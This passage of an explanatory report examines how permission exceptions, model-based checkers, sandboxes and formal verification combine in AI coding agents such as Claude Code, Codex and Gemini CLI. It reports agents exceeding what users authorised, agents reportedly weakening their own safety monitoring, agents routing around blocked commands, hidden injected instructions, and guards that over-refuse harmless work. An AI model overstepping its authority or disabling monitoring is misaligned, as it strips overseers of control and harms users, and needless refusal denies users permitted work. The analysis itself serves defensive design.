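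Organisations can make the checker stricter or looser, but either change can have side effects. If an administrator writes a list of block rules without the entry `"$defaults"`, the new list replaces the built-in one of the same kind. Adding a single prohibition can therefore remove the existing ones against production releases and force pushes, which overwrite a repository's history. A developer's personal allow entry can also override an organisation's ordinary block rule inside the checker. For a firm prohibition, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the organisation's managed settings, which blocks the action before it reaches the checker.

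### What other makers document

Codex relies more on its sandbox. Actions that stay inside it run without review, and only requests to cross its boundary go to the user or the reviewer agent. Trębacz and colleagues report that in a typical 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer. The safety of the 9,280 depends on how well the boundary is drawn. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could take actions inside the sandbox that the reviewer never sees.

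In Codex's normal mode, the project folder is writable except for a few protected locations. Codex protects fewer locations than Claude Code does, but more firmly. OpenAI names Git's folder, `.agents` and `.codex`. Codex makes these folders and their contents read-only, and the operating system enforces this on any program that a sandboxed command starts. In Claude Code's auto mode, the checker can approve a write to most protected files. Users can protect more locations in Codex, and an example in OpenAI's documentation keeps the settings for development containers read-only while the rest of the project stays writable.

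For commands outside the sandbox, OpenAI recommends narrow allow rules and warns against allowing all `python` or `curl` commands, because broad rules "often erase the very boundary Auto-review is meant to guard". Anthropic found the same interaction. OpenAI's documented response is to advise users, while Claude Code suspends the broad rule. Advice leaves users in control, but it does little for those who wrote a broad rule months ago and have forgotten it.

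OpenAI's own staff work under rules that follow this advice. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) shows one rule that allows viewing and listing pull requests and another that allows inspecting Kubernetes, a system that manages groups of servers. Each rule includes a written justification, such as "Allows Kubernetes resource inspection for debugging." The justification gives later readers the rule's purpose, but not the conditions the rule depends on. For example, reading information from a server is safer when the agent can't send it anywhere, and OpenAI also restricts the agent's network access. Someone who loosened the network policy would find nothing in the justification to suggest that the inspection rule should be reviewed too.

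Codex also has a narrow exception for actions that the reviewer has refused. The user can approve one retry of the exact action in the same context. The retry still goes to the reviewer, which can refuse again. A saved rule for similar commands would be more convenient, but it would keep applying after circumstances changed.

In VS Code's Copilot sessions, Microsoft's exception for read-only and sandboxed commands depends on what a command does and where it runs.

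Google builds the exceptions in Gemini CLI into approval modes. Google's *Core concepts* describes a default mode that requires approval before the agent writes files or runs shell commands, an "auto-edit" mode that applies file changes automatically but still requires approval for shell commands, and a mode that requires no approval. The auto-edit mode is similar to Claude Code's exception for project edits, but in Gemini CLI a person reviews the shell commands.

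Gemini CLI also lets a rule's author specify the modes in which the rule applies. A user could allow Python commands only in the default mode, and the rule would have no effect in a mode with less supervision. This would avoid the conflict that was fixed in Claude Code by suspending rules, without needing a list of dangerous programs. But according to Google, a rule with no specified mode is always active, so the protection depends on authors considering other modes when they write the rule.

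## What changes when a model decides whether an exception applies?

A Gemini CLI rule that allows Python commands only in the default mode is a written exception. Anyone can read its condition, and the program evaluates it the same way every time. Claude Code's checker applies an exception for actions the user has asked for. No setting records whether the user asked, so a model reads the conversation and decides.

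### Exceptions in prose

Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes how the checker's rules override one another:

1. A hard denial blocks the action, whatever the user has said.
2. A soft denial blocks a destructive action unless step 3 or 4 lifts it.
3. An allow entry makes an exception to a soft denial.
4. Explicit intent lifts any soft denial that remains, if the user's message "directly and specifically" describes the action.

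By this standard, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, but "force-push this branch" does. A user might also write "make the remote branch match mine", which may require a force push without naming one, and nobody can tell from the rule what the checker will decide in that case.

The entries are ordinary sentences. One of Anthropic's examples allows releases to a staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system, because "staging is isolated from production and resets nightly". Unlike most allow rules, this one includes its own justification, which the checker can weigh. But if someone later connects staging to the live customer database, the rule will still contain the outdated justification, and the checker may keep relying on it.

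A written rule is cruder than a model's judgment, but the user knows what it will do. An ask rule for `git push` stops every push, including the harmless ones. A user can also type "don't push until I review", and the checker will enforce that. But the harness shortens long conversations to save space, and Anthropic warns that the boundary can be lost if the message stating it is removed. When the checker blocks something, most sessions show only "Blocked by classifier", so the user can't find out why an exception didn't apply.

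### Where consent ends

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the checker, which works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length about anything the first flags.

The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees' ordinary work, while the full checker wrongly blocked 0.4%. At these rates, an agent that makes a hundred calls would be wrongly blocked eight or nine times by the first stage alone and usually not at all by the full checker.

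The second stage also clears some dangerous actions. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent, trying to help, went beyond what the user had authorised. The first stage missed 6.6% of them, and the full checker missed 17%, or about nine cases. With so few cases, the full checker's true miss rate is uncertain, and a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission for a force push. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions but found no fix that didn't "cost more than it gains".

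The checker can apply a justification beyond the case it was given for. For example, someone who approves the deletion of one old branch may have inspected that branch first. If the checker treats the approval as also covering a second branch, it relies on an inspection of the second branch that nobody made.

Agents can make the same mistake about their own instructions. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

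Part of the difficulty is that the checker has limited information. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations and the tools' output. This prevents the agent from talking the checker into an approval and keeps hostile text in web pages from reaching the checker. But if an agent cancels job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that job, the checker can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

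Anthropic also tested the checker with other combinations of inputs. Restoring the removed text made it worse at catching overeager actions. Removing both that text and the user's messages led to the fewest misses, but the checker then blocked things users had plainly asked for.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the scope of consent directly. Each of its fifty scenarios has one fixed operation, such as a refund, and four versions of the evidence for permission. Two versions authorise the operation and two don't, perhaps because someone has withdrawn a delegation. A reviewer that always approves or always refuses gets half of the versions wrong.

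Two of eight guard setups made no mistakes on the 160 test cases. Three others approved 6 to 17 of the 80 forbidden operations and refused 8 to 15 of the 80 authorised ones. A guard model trained to spot harmful content approved 72 of the forbidden operations, presumably because refunds don't look harmful.

Repeated runs of the same model on the same cases also gave different totals. In one setup, a small model failed to produce a readable answer for about three-quarters of the cases. The harness blocked all of those, so counting blocked operations would have made the model look strict in cases where it had given no readable decision.

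### The tired reviewer

The usual defence of a fallible checker is that people do worse. In Anthropic's August experiment, the 1,053 paid testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the checker blocked 89%. Anthropic also gives the number that only one of them caught, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
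| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the checker and a tester, they would have stopped 943 instead of the 937 that the checker stopped alone, so people as inattentive as these testers add almost nothing as a second guard.

If the two kinds of mistake were unrelated, multiplying the two miss rates would give about 100 that got past both, slightly fewer than the actual 110. The gap is small, but it weakens the argument for loosening one guard because another is in place.

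As Willison pointed out, 11% of the commands still got through the checker.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded them for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and found it in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and the flagging may not have worked the same way in both modes.

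### Why the miss rates differ so much

The tests behind the 17% figure in March and the 11% figure in August are too different to show progress. In March, the agent was working on something the user wanted, and the hard part was deciding how much the request covered. In August, the commands were clearly dangerous, and the testers had presumably asked for nothing like them. The August test mostly measures whether the checker detects danger, which it already did in most of the March misses.

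An outside test shows how much the rate can vary. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 administrative tasks with deliberately vague limits. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job" for a ticket when similarly named jobs belong to other people. The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and 115 went ahead.

Of those 115, 51 were file edits inside the project, which never go to the checker. The checker missed 64 (70.3%) of the 91 unsafe actions it judged and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones. It blocked actions more often on high-risk targets such as production queues, but wrong blocks rose much faster than correct ones. The model Claude Opus did the grading, and a person who rechecked 50 of its labels agreed with 44.

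| Test in 2026 | Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Anthropic, March | 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | 142 in deliberately vague tasks | 81% |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |

Ji and colleagues say their rate can't be compared with the 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Each of these figures applies to a particular mix of actions, so none of them is the checker's miss rate in general.

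The best evidence of improvement comes from a two-week exercise in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the checker before and after Anthropic strengthened it. The checker's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic improved the checker mainly by giving it more facts, such as whether a repository is public.

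Tests from October also suggest that missing facts are a large part of the problem. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally removes old build files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project. In one of the paper's two projects, it removes only the build files, and in the other it removes the source code and its history. A checker that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

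A test of Claude Code's auto mode used a different company's model as the checker, so the results apply to the design more than to Anthropic's product. Of 682 tasks, 14.8% ended in harm, compared with 19.7% when the same agent ran without approval. In a second set of tasks, where the harm was hidden inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, 62.7% ended in harm.

Wu and colleagues then ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and gave the checker a short report of the command's effects. Harm on the second set fell to 6.9%, which a stricter checker would not have achieved. In their own harness, adding the report reduced the share of harmless commands blocked, among those that looked identical to the dangerous ones, from 61.8% to 1.0%. The method works only for effects that the harness can undo, so the isolated copy has no network access.

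### How much of the telephone comparison survives

The definition of a path around a guard starts with the condition B + E1 ⊨ R, meaning that the system satisfies the requirement with the first exception alone. If a model decides whether E1 applies, this condition is probably false even before E2 is added, because the model will sometimes be wrong. A developer can only estimate how often the system violates R and check whether adding E2 makes violations more common.

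Even that estimate can go out of date without any change to the checker. If users write allow rules for the commands they run most, those commands stop reaching the checker. The commands that still reach it are a harder mix, and nobody has measured the miss rate on that mix.

Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, trace the difficulty to missing specifications. A tax program has a specification that determines whether its output is right for each input, and if its parts are right, so is the total. Developers use machine learning where nobody can write such a specification, and they expect some wrong answers. In one of the paper's examples, a system writes captions for pictures by passing the output of one model to the next. It described a teddy bear at a keyboard as sitting on a computer. When researchers corrected the first model's list of detected objects,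 the caption got worse and included a person who wasn't there.

A better component can therefore make the whole system worse, which means that an improved checker needs testing together with the exceptions around it.

Kästner and colleagues don't think this makes the older work irrelevant. Most ordinary software also has informal or incomplete specifications, and feature interactions often come from assumptions that nobody wrote down. Call screening, for example, assumed that a call always reaches the number dialled. This explanation applies fairly well to agents too, but we can't hope to prove that the part of the system a model decides is free of such interactions.

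Agents also differ from telephone features because they look for ways to finish a task. Call forwarding only sends a call to the number in its settings. In the test by Ji and colleagues, agents that couldn't find the expected command often edited the project's data files instead. They used the tool they had, and the researchers saw no attempt to evade the checker. An agent may reach a gap simply by persisting, whereas two telephone customers might hit it by coincidence.

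Claude Code limits this persistence. After a block, it tells the agent to find a safer approach and not to work around the refusal, and after three blocks in a row it returns to manual approval. A fallible guard may still let one of three attempts through. If each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. Real attempts at the same goal resemble each other, so the true figure could be much lower.

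### Guarantees or judgement

Doshi and colleagues argue that checks of this kind improve reliability but provide no guarantees. A persistent attacker needs to succeed only once, and even a rare leak of medical records may be unacceptable. They describe a calendar agent that moves a work meeting because of a medical appointment and names the appointment in its message to colleagues. A model reviewing the message might not realise that the appointment's title is sensitive. They would replace the model's judgement with a fixed rule that no e-mail may contain data private to someone other than the recipient, and they accept that this will limit what the agent can do.

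Defenders of the checker reply that fixed rules miss context. For example, `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes, which is harmless if there are none but can destroy a day's work. Anthropic now shows the checker the state of the repository before such a command runs. An ordinary program can also look up that state and apply a written condition to it, so the example supports Doshi's side as much as Anthropic's.

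A model adds little when a condition can be written exactly. Jing and colleagues also tested 1,215 requests whose correct answers came from ordinary policy software of the kind AWS uses in Cedar. The best model got 99.1% right. It wrongly refused ten requests and wrongly approved one, letting a user view a folder because he owned a document inside it. A second model, added as a check, caught the wrong approval but refused 171 legitimate requests.

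Policy software can't work out whether "clean up the PR" includes a force push. The calendar agent's rule has a similar gap, because it can't protect the appointment until something labels it as private. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that labels take a lot of work to write by hand and are unreliable when software infers them, and they want tool makers to supply them. If a model assigns the labels, the guarantee covers only the data the model labels correctly.

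Reviewer fatigue is a strong argument against manual approval, but not against deny rules or sandboxes, which don't rely on a reviewer's attention. Anthropic concedes that for someone who really examines every action, switching to the checker is "arguably a regression". Doshi and colleagues would still ask people about ambiguous or high-stakes actions, but they warn that too many requests wear people down. Their proposal therefore depends on how many requests remain after the fixed rules handle the rest, and they give no figure.

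## Can formal verification find these paths before deployment?

Where fixed rules decide what an agent can do, a program can search through their consequences before anyone uses the agent. Engineers call this formal verification, and it takes four steps:

1. Describe each tool by what it reads and what it changes.
2. Describe the guards and exceptions by which calls need approval and which run without it.
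3. State the outcome that must never happen.
4. Run a program that looks for a series of permitted steps leading to that outcome.

If the program finds such a series, it reports the series as a counterexample, a concrete case in which the requirement fails. The program can be a model checker or an SMT solver. A model checker starts from the initial state and follows every possible step until it stops reaching new states. An SMT solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. Engineers write constraints that require the system to start normally, take a certain number of permitted steps and end in the forbidden outcome, so any solution is a counterexample.

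### The contact list in logic

Three yes-or-no facts about Marta's entry are enough to model the contact list. All three are false at the start:

- *out*: her stored address is outside the company.
- *ok*: a person has approved that address.
- *leak*: a message has gone to an outside address with no approval along the way.

E1 lets messages to contacts labelled "internal" skip approval, and E2 does the same for changes to contacts. Each is true when the exception is in force. In the notation below, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and a prime mark gives a fact's value after the step. The agent can take two steps:

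- **Edit** (store Marta's personal address): out′ = true, and ok′ = ok ∨ ¬E2
- **Send** (mail her the sales figures): leak′ = leak ∨ (out ∧ ¬ok ∧ E1)

Without E2, a person has to approve the edit, so *ok* becomes true. A message leaks if the address is outside, nobody approved it, and E1 lets the message skip approval. Requirement R is that *leak* stays false in every state the agent can reach.

With both exceptions in force, a model checker reaches three states:

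| State | out | ok | leak | How the search gets there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | false | Start |
| 2 | true | false | false | Edit from state 1 |
| 3 | true | false | **true** | Send from state 2 |

The counterexample is an edit followed by a send. With E1 alone, the edit makes *ok* true, and with E2 alone, sending can't make *leak* true, so the search finds no counterexample for either exception by itself.

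In the repaired harness, E1 applies only if Marta's current address is inside the company. The rule for sending becomes:

leak′ = leak ∨ (out ∧ ¬ok ∧ E1 ∧ ¬out)

An address can't be both outside and inside, so sending never makes *leak* true. The search now stops after states 1 and 2 because no further step leads to a new state, so the result holds for sequences of any length.

The result also holds whatever the language model decides to do, because the formal model allows either step at any time. So a developer doesn't need to estimate how often the agent would edit before sending.

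An SMT solver would treat the problem slightly differently. Write s₀, s₁ and s₂ for the states before, between and after two steps. The solver looks for a solution to:

start(s₀) ∧ step(s₀, s₁) ∧ step(s₁, s₂) ∧ leak(s₂)

Formal verification finds an unsafe path before the repair and none afterwards. But the formula it checks covers only two steps, and a one-step version would have passed the original, unsafe rules. Engineers can raise the limit or prove that longer sequences don't change the result.

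Choosing the facts is harder than running the search. An administrator who thinks of "internal" as a fixed property of a contact might leave out the address. The model would then contain E1's justification as an assumption, and the search would find both exceptions safe. It helps to describe each tool separately, without thinking about the exceptions. The contact editor writes the address field and the mail tool reads it, and both facts should be in the tools' documentation. The search then finds the connection between the two exceptions without anyone having to notice it in advance.

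### The limit found in 1976

No procedure can answer questions like this for every possible system. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models a computer's permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or other object. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program in that row has over the object in that column. If certain cells contain certain rights, a command can add or delete rights, or create or destroy rows and columns. For example, one command lets a file's owner give someone else the right to read it.

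The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that didn't have it. Harrison and his co-authors proved that no algorithm can answer this in general. In their proof, the table imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that can run any program by reading and writing symbols on a long tape. Each row of the table represents a position on the tape, the rights in that row record the symbol there, and each command carries out one of the machine's moves. A certain right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always predict whether this right appears could also predict whether any given program reaches its final state, which mathematicians had already proved impossible.

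The proof relies on an unlimited supply of new rows. If the commands can't create any, the table has only finitely many possible contents, and a program can in principle check them all. This may still take far too long, since Harrison and colleagues showed that this version of the problem probably requires exponentially many steps.

They also gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single operation, a case they called "not terribly realistic". Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the proof of how hard this case is. The proof treated these systems as monotonic, meaning that deleting a right could never help cause a leak.

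The 1976 result does not apply to the contact-list model because three yes-or-no facts allow at most eight states. Fifty facts would allow about 10¹⁵. A real agent can create files, contacts and other agents without a fixed limit, so an engineer has to choose limits, such as five contacts and twenty files, and the verification holds only up to that size. The 1976 result does not apply to Spera's model of capabilities either, because an agent in that model can only gain capabilities, so a fast algorithm can compute everything it could ever reach.

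Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result "should not dampen the spirits" of people verifying operating systems, who only had to consider restricted or individual cases. Most practical tools since then have been strongly restricted, analysing one request at a time and leaving out sequences.

### Checking one request at a time

*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) describes Margrave, a tool that reads policies written in XACML, a standard language for access rules. Margrave turns each policy into a diagram that gives the decision for every combination of roles, actions and resources.

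Their running example is a university's grading policy, which must ensure that nobody can both assign and receive final grades. Professors can assign them and students can receive them, so the policy meets this requirement as long as no professor is also a student. Then the university lets relatives of professors take classes and receive grades. Margrave reports a violation by someone who holds both roles, such as a professor married to another professor. Each rule is reasonable, and no rule for combining them would have prevented the violation. Fisler and colleagues repaired the policy by adding a constraint that nobody holds both roles.

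Many organisations never write down their requirements, so Margrave can also do a change-impact analysis, which compares two versions of a policy and lists every request that gets a different answer. In one test, the researchers carelessly gave teaching assistants the same rights as professors. The comparison listed eight newly permitted requests, including four concerning final grades, which the change should not have affected. Someone still has to read the list to notice such a mistake. Comparing two versions of the policy for a real conference-management program took two milliseconds. Checking the same policy against twelve requirements revealed several errors, some caused by the researchers' modelling and others apparently real.

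A change-impact analysis would probably not have prevented the leak at Marta's company. When the administrator adds E2, the only requests whose outcomes change are edits to contacts, which now run without approval, as the administrator intended. A message to a given contact at a given address gets the same decision as before, so the analysis's list of changes is complete but doesn't reveal the leak.

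Amazon uses an SMT solver to check its cloud customers' access policies. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe the tool, Zelkova, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. Zelkova turns each policy, including its deny-overrides rule, into a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. Its basic operation is to compare two policies. If X and Y are their formulas, the first policy is no more permissive than the second when X ⇒ Y holds for every request. A customer can state a requirement by writing a second policy that allows the most anyone should be able to do, and the solver looks for a request that the first policy allows and the second does not.

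In one of the paper's examples, a policy lets everyone read a course's files, and a sensible-looking deny rule blocks students from the exam answers. Because the rule covers only students, anyone else on the internet can read the answers. Pattern matching makes checking policies for such gaps very hard in the worst case. In practice, Zelkova completes 99% of its checks in under 160 milliseconds, and AWS runs it many millions of times a day.

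Amazon's engineers designed Cedar, the policy language that AWS's gateway now uses to guard agents' tool calls, to make this kind of analysis easier. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) report in *Cedar* that the language's translation into solver constraints misses no violations and raises no false alarms, and that the solver always reaches an answer. In their tests, translating and solving took 75 milliseconds on average.

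Formal analysis can catch a badly rewritten exception, as an example from a to-do list application shows. Originally, one policy lets every user create lists and see the lists they own, and another forbids interns to create lists. A developer then removes the prohibition and excludes interns in the permission itself. An equivalence check of the old and new policies returns a counterexample in which an intern named Aaron can no longer see his own lists. The new exclusion applies to both creating and seeing lists, and limiting it to creating them fixes the problem.

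AWS has released such checks as open-source tools, including one that tests whether a change grants "any new, unintended permissions". Its gateway service for agents can draft Cedar policies from plain English. AWS says the service uses automated reasoning to flag drafts that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy.

Cedar's analysis could have warned Marta's company about E1 alone, before E2 was added. It searches over all possible data as well as all possible requests. If the company had written E1 as a Cedar policy and asked whether a message could go outside without approval, the analysis would have found that one could, to a contact labelled "internal" with an outside address. The administrator would probably have objected that no such contact existed and added that as an assumption. E2 later makes the assumption false, but an analysis of single requests cannot detect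 this. The repaired rule passes the same check without any assumption about the data.

### What researchers have checked in agents

Only one of four recent projects on agents searches sequences of tool calls before deployment. In that project, Doshi and colleagues modelled their calendar agent in Alloy, a language whose analyser checks every case up to a chosen size. The model has steps, tools and messages, with labels for private data. It defines a hazard as private data reaching a tool that shouldn't receive it.

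Without any policies, the analyser quickly found private data going into an external e-mail. With the policies and confirmation steps in place, it found no violation up to its limit. It also confirmed that the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and e-mail the participants. This last check matters because a policy that blocked every call would satisfy any prohibition.

Doshi and colleagues demonstrated this on an agent with three tools. They deliberately chose a narrow agent because they think it is hard to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one. Coding agents are among the most general, so they are a much harder case. Policy size may be another obstacle. When Fisler and colleagues wrote their conference policy in Alloy in the most natural way, Alloy ran out of memory on less than a third of the policy, though this was on a 2005 computer.

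In the other three projects, much of the checking happens while the agent runs. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) starts with a company's written policy, such as an airline's rules for changing bookings. A language model turns the sentences into candidate rules, and an ordinary program that needs no solver compares each candidate with the list of tools. The program repaired or rejected 37% of the candidates for an airline and 13% for an online shop because they couldn't work as written. One candidate blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that log customers in.

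The surviving rules then act as a guard. In tests with a small open-weight model, the guard cut the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop agent. A looser reading of when customers must confirm a change lowers the airline agent's unguarded rate to 36.8%, but the drop is still large. With the guard, the airline agent changed data a third as often and completed no fewer tasks.

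Yu and colleagues check rules mostly one at a time, and they show that this can miss conflicts between rules. They wrote a file with two rules, each of which blocked the tool that would satisfy the other. Both rules passed the check, but together they made both tools unusable. Interactions between guards can therefore block legitimate work as well as let through actions that should be blocked.

Their banking tests show the opposite failure. The policy allows payments to anyone in the account's payment history, which is a sensible exception for regular bills. In 8 of 288 tests with hostile instructions hidden in the data, every rule worked as written, but the agent still made a payment the user hadn't wanted to a payee from that history. None of the money went to the attacker's account.

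Rules about the order of calls are common. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed open-source projects with instruction files for coding agents and found that 90% had at least one, such as a rule against committing code before running the tests. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules. Before each tool call, an SMT solver checks whether the calls so far, plus the new one, can still satisfy all the rules. If they can't, the agent has to produce a different call.

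Kamath and colleagues prove that a call which passes this check never breaks a rule. On a customer-service benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, followed the policy in 77.4% of cases on its own and 100% with Agent-C. The share of tasks it completed rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. The perfect score is expected from the proof, so the rise in completed tasks is more informative, though neither result measures whether the rules were the right ones.

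The contact list shows how easily a rule can be slightly wrong. In Agent-C's notation, a company might write:

Before(send(contact = c), outside(c), approve(contact = d), c == d)

This means if a contact's address is outside the company, a person must have approved that contact before the agent sends anything. The rule blocks the path through Marta's entry. But "before" means at any earlier time in the session, so one approval for Marta also covers every later message to her, whatever it contains. The guard designed by Yu and colleagues avoids this by making each confirmation valid for only one attempt.

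FAVA follows data from one step to the next. A language model reads the task and the agent's instructions and records what is secret, what the agent may do and where data may go. An ordinary program turns this record into a graph of the agent's steps, and labels such as "secret" spread along its connections. Before each action with an outside effect, an SMT solver checks the graph against rules such as this one:

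for every step v: ¬(secret data reaches v ∧ v can send to the network)

FAVA made the expected decision in 90.5% of 801 test cases, but the average combines very different results. On two of the four test sets, it blocked 497 of 504 dangerous tasks but allowed only 3 of 72 harmless ones. On one of these sets, a simple text filter that blocked everything scored the same as FAVA. On the other two sets, which supplied structured or labelled information, FAVA got all 225 cases right.

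The solver seems to work well once it has a correct graph, but getting that graph from ordinary language is difficult. Zhang and colleagues designed FAVA to block an action when the extracted record is ambiguous, even if the solver finds nothing wrong, and they acknowledge that this is why it refuses so many harmless tasks. A team using it for real work would probably start adding exceptions within days.

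### Which of the six mechanisms each method can catch

The table compares the three kinds of analysis on the six ways exceptions can combine. The entries follow from how each method works, since no study has tested all three on the same cases.

| Mechanism | One request at a time (Margrave, Zelkova, Cedar) | Sequences before deployment (model checkers, Alloy) | Each call at run time (Agent-C, FAVA, NOMOS) |
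|---|---|---|---|
| A name that comes to refer to something else | Finds the dangerous data, but not the step that creates it | Yes, if the model includes what the name refers to | Yes, if the rule looks up the current value |
| Data that the agent can change | Finds the dangerous data, but not that the agent can write it | Yes, if the model includes the agent's edits | Only if a rule covers the edit |
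| A check that comes too late in the order | Only among rules in the same policy | Yes, if the model includes the order of checks | Only if no exception can skip the run-time check |
| A rule that outlives its setting | Yes, if the request records the current mode | Yes, if changing the mode is a step | Yes, if the rule refers to the current mode |
| A weaker check for large or slow cases | Finds that large files skip the scan, but not that the agent can create one | Yes, if the model includes file sizes and archives | Yes, if a rule refuses unscanned files |
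| Authority passed through another component | Only if the request names the original user | Yes, if the model tracks both the user and the agent | Only if the record includes the original user |

A search over sequences can find all six, but only if the model includes a particular detail for each. Engineers can use the mechanisms as a checklist when deciding what to include in the model. None of the details is unusual. Harrison and colleagues already included a form of borrowed authority in 1976, with a command that lets one user read a file through another user who has access to it.

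A run-time check can fail when its facts come from data that the agent can change. The NOMOS guard accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't unlock a payment by stating that the user approved it. But if the agent changes a label in the address book, a tool will later return that label as an ordinary result, and the guard will accept it.

### What a proof leaves out

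A proof covers only the tools in the formal model. AWS says its gateway checks all the tool traffic that passes through it, but an agent that can also run commands on its own machine may have other ways to reach the same services. If the model leaves those out, a correct proof may not apply to the system the company actually runs.

Shell commands are especially hard to model. FAVA treats the whole shell as one destination for data, without tracking what a command does inside it. A more detailed checker has to parse each command exactly as the shell does, and Joshi's catalogue of harness failures includes a checker that didn't. Even correct parsing may not reveal what a command such as `make clean` will do, because that depends on the project's files. An engineer can avoid the problem by assuming that a shell command might do anything the sandbox permits. The proof then depends on the sandbox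 instead of the command's text, but the search will report many dangers that ordinary commands would never cause.

Agent-C's guarantee assumes that no other process modifies the tools' data during a run. A shared office address book doesn't meet this condition, because a colleague could edit Marta's entry between the check and the message.

Missing requirements can make a system look safer than it is. Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, then had a second model review a sample of the results. The review led them to two gaps in the rules for the shop. After they filled the gaps, the measured violation rate with the guard in place rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent's recorded behaviour had not changed.

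The checker can also have faults. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation. If that policy is a prohibition, the action it was meant to stop may go ahead. Cedar's validator catches most such errors in advance if the developer supplies a description of the application's data. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) warns that small mistakes in translating policies for a solver can silently make an analysis wrong, and that tests alone rarely reveal them. AWS therefore requires a formal proof for each new Cedar analysis.

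Even then, the proofs are about a mathematical model of Cedar, and customers run a separate program written in a different language. Cutler and colleagues test whether the program matches the model by running both on large numbers of random inputs and comparing the answers. Most agent harnesses have no such model, so a team that verifies a simplified description of its harness still has to find out whether the real one behaves the same way.

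## Can testing find them, and how many combinations must be tried?

A test runs the real harness, so it can expose faults that a simplified description leaves out. But each test covers only one configuration of exceptions, so testing every configuration of ten exceptions that can each be on or off takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, tests.

### Six tests for ten exceptions

A tester who is looking for failures caused by two exceptions has to try every pair, which takes far fewer tests than trying every configuration. Ten exceptions form 45 pairs. Each pair has four combinations of values, because each exception can be on or off, so there are 180 combinations in all. But one test sets all ten exceptions and therefore covers 45 combinations at once. Six well-chosen tests can cover all 180. In this example, the letters A to J stand for the exceptions:

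| Test | Exceptions that are on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

*Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022) describes this construction, which dates from the 1970s, for users of a mathematics program. Every exception is off in test 1 and on in three of the other five tests, and no two exceptions have the same three. There are ten ways to choose three tests from five, so the construction can handle up to ten exceptions. Any two exceptions are both on in at least one test, because 3 + 3 is more than 5. Each is also on in some test where the other is off, because their sets of three differ.

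The number of tests grows slowly. By the same construction, ten tests are enough for 126 exceptions.

Such a set of tests is a covering array. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) defines the on-off kind as a table of 0s and 1s in which any *t* columns contain all 2ᵗ possible sequences of 0s and 1s. Here each column is an exception, each row is a test and *t* is 2. Engineers call the method t-way testing. A tutorial from NIST (2019), the US standards institute, gives an example with groups of three. Ten on-off settings form 120 such groups with eight combinations each, and about a dozen tests can cover them all. Testers can generate the arrays with tools such as ACTS and PICT, both listed in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026).

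Testing a real harness with every exception turned on can miss problems, because one setting can hide another. Claude Code's allow rules, for example, have no effect in the mode that skips approval requests, so a tester learns nothing about them in that mode. A single configuration might be enough if exceptions only removed checks. In Spera's model, a path that two exceptions open stays open when the other eight are on, so a tester could turn on all ten and look for open paths.

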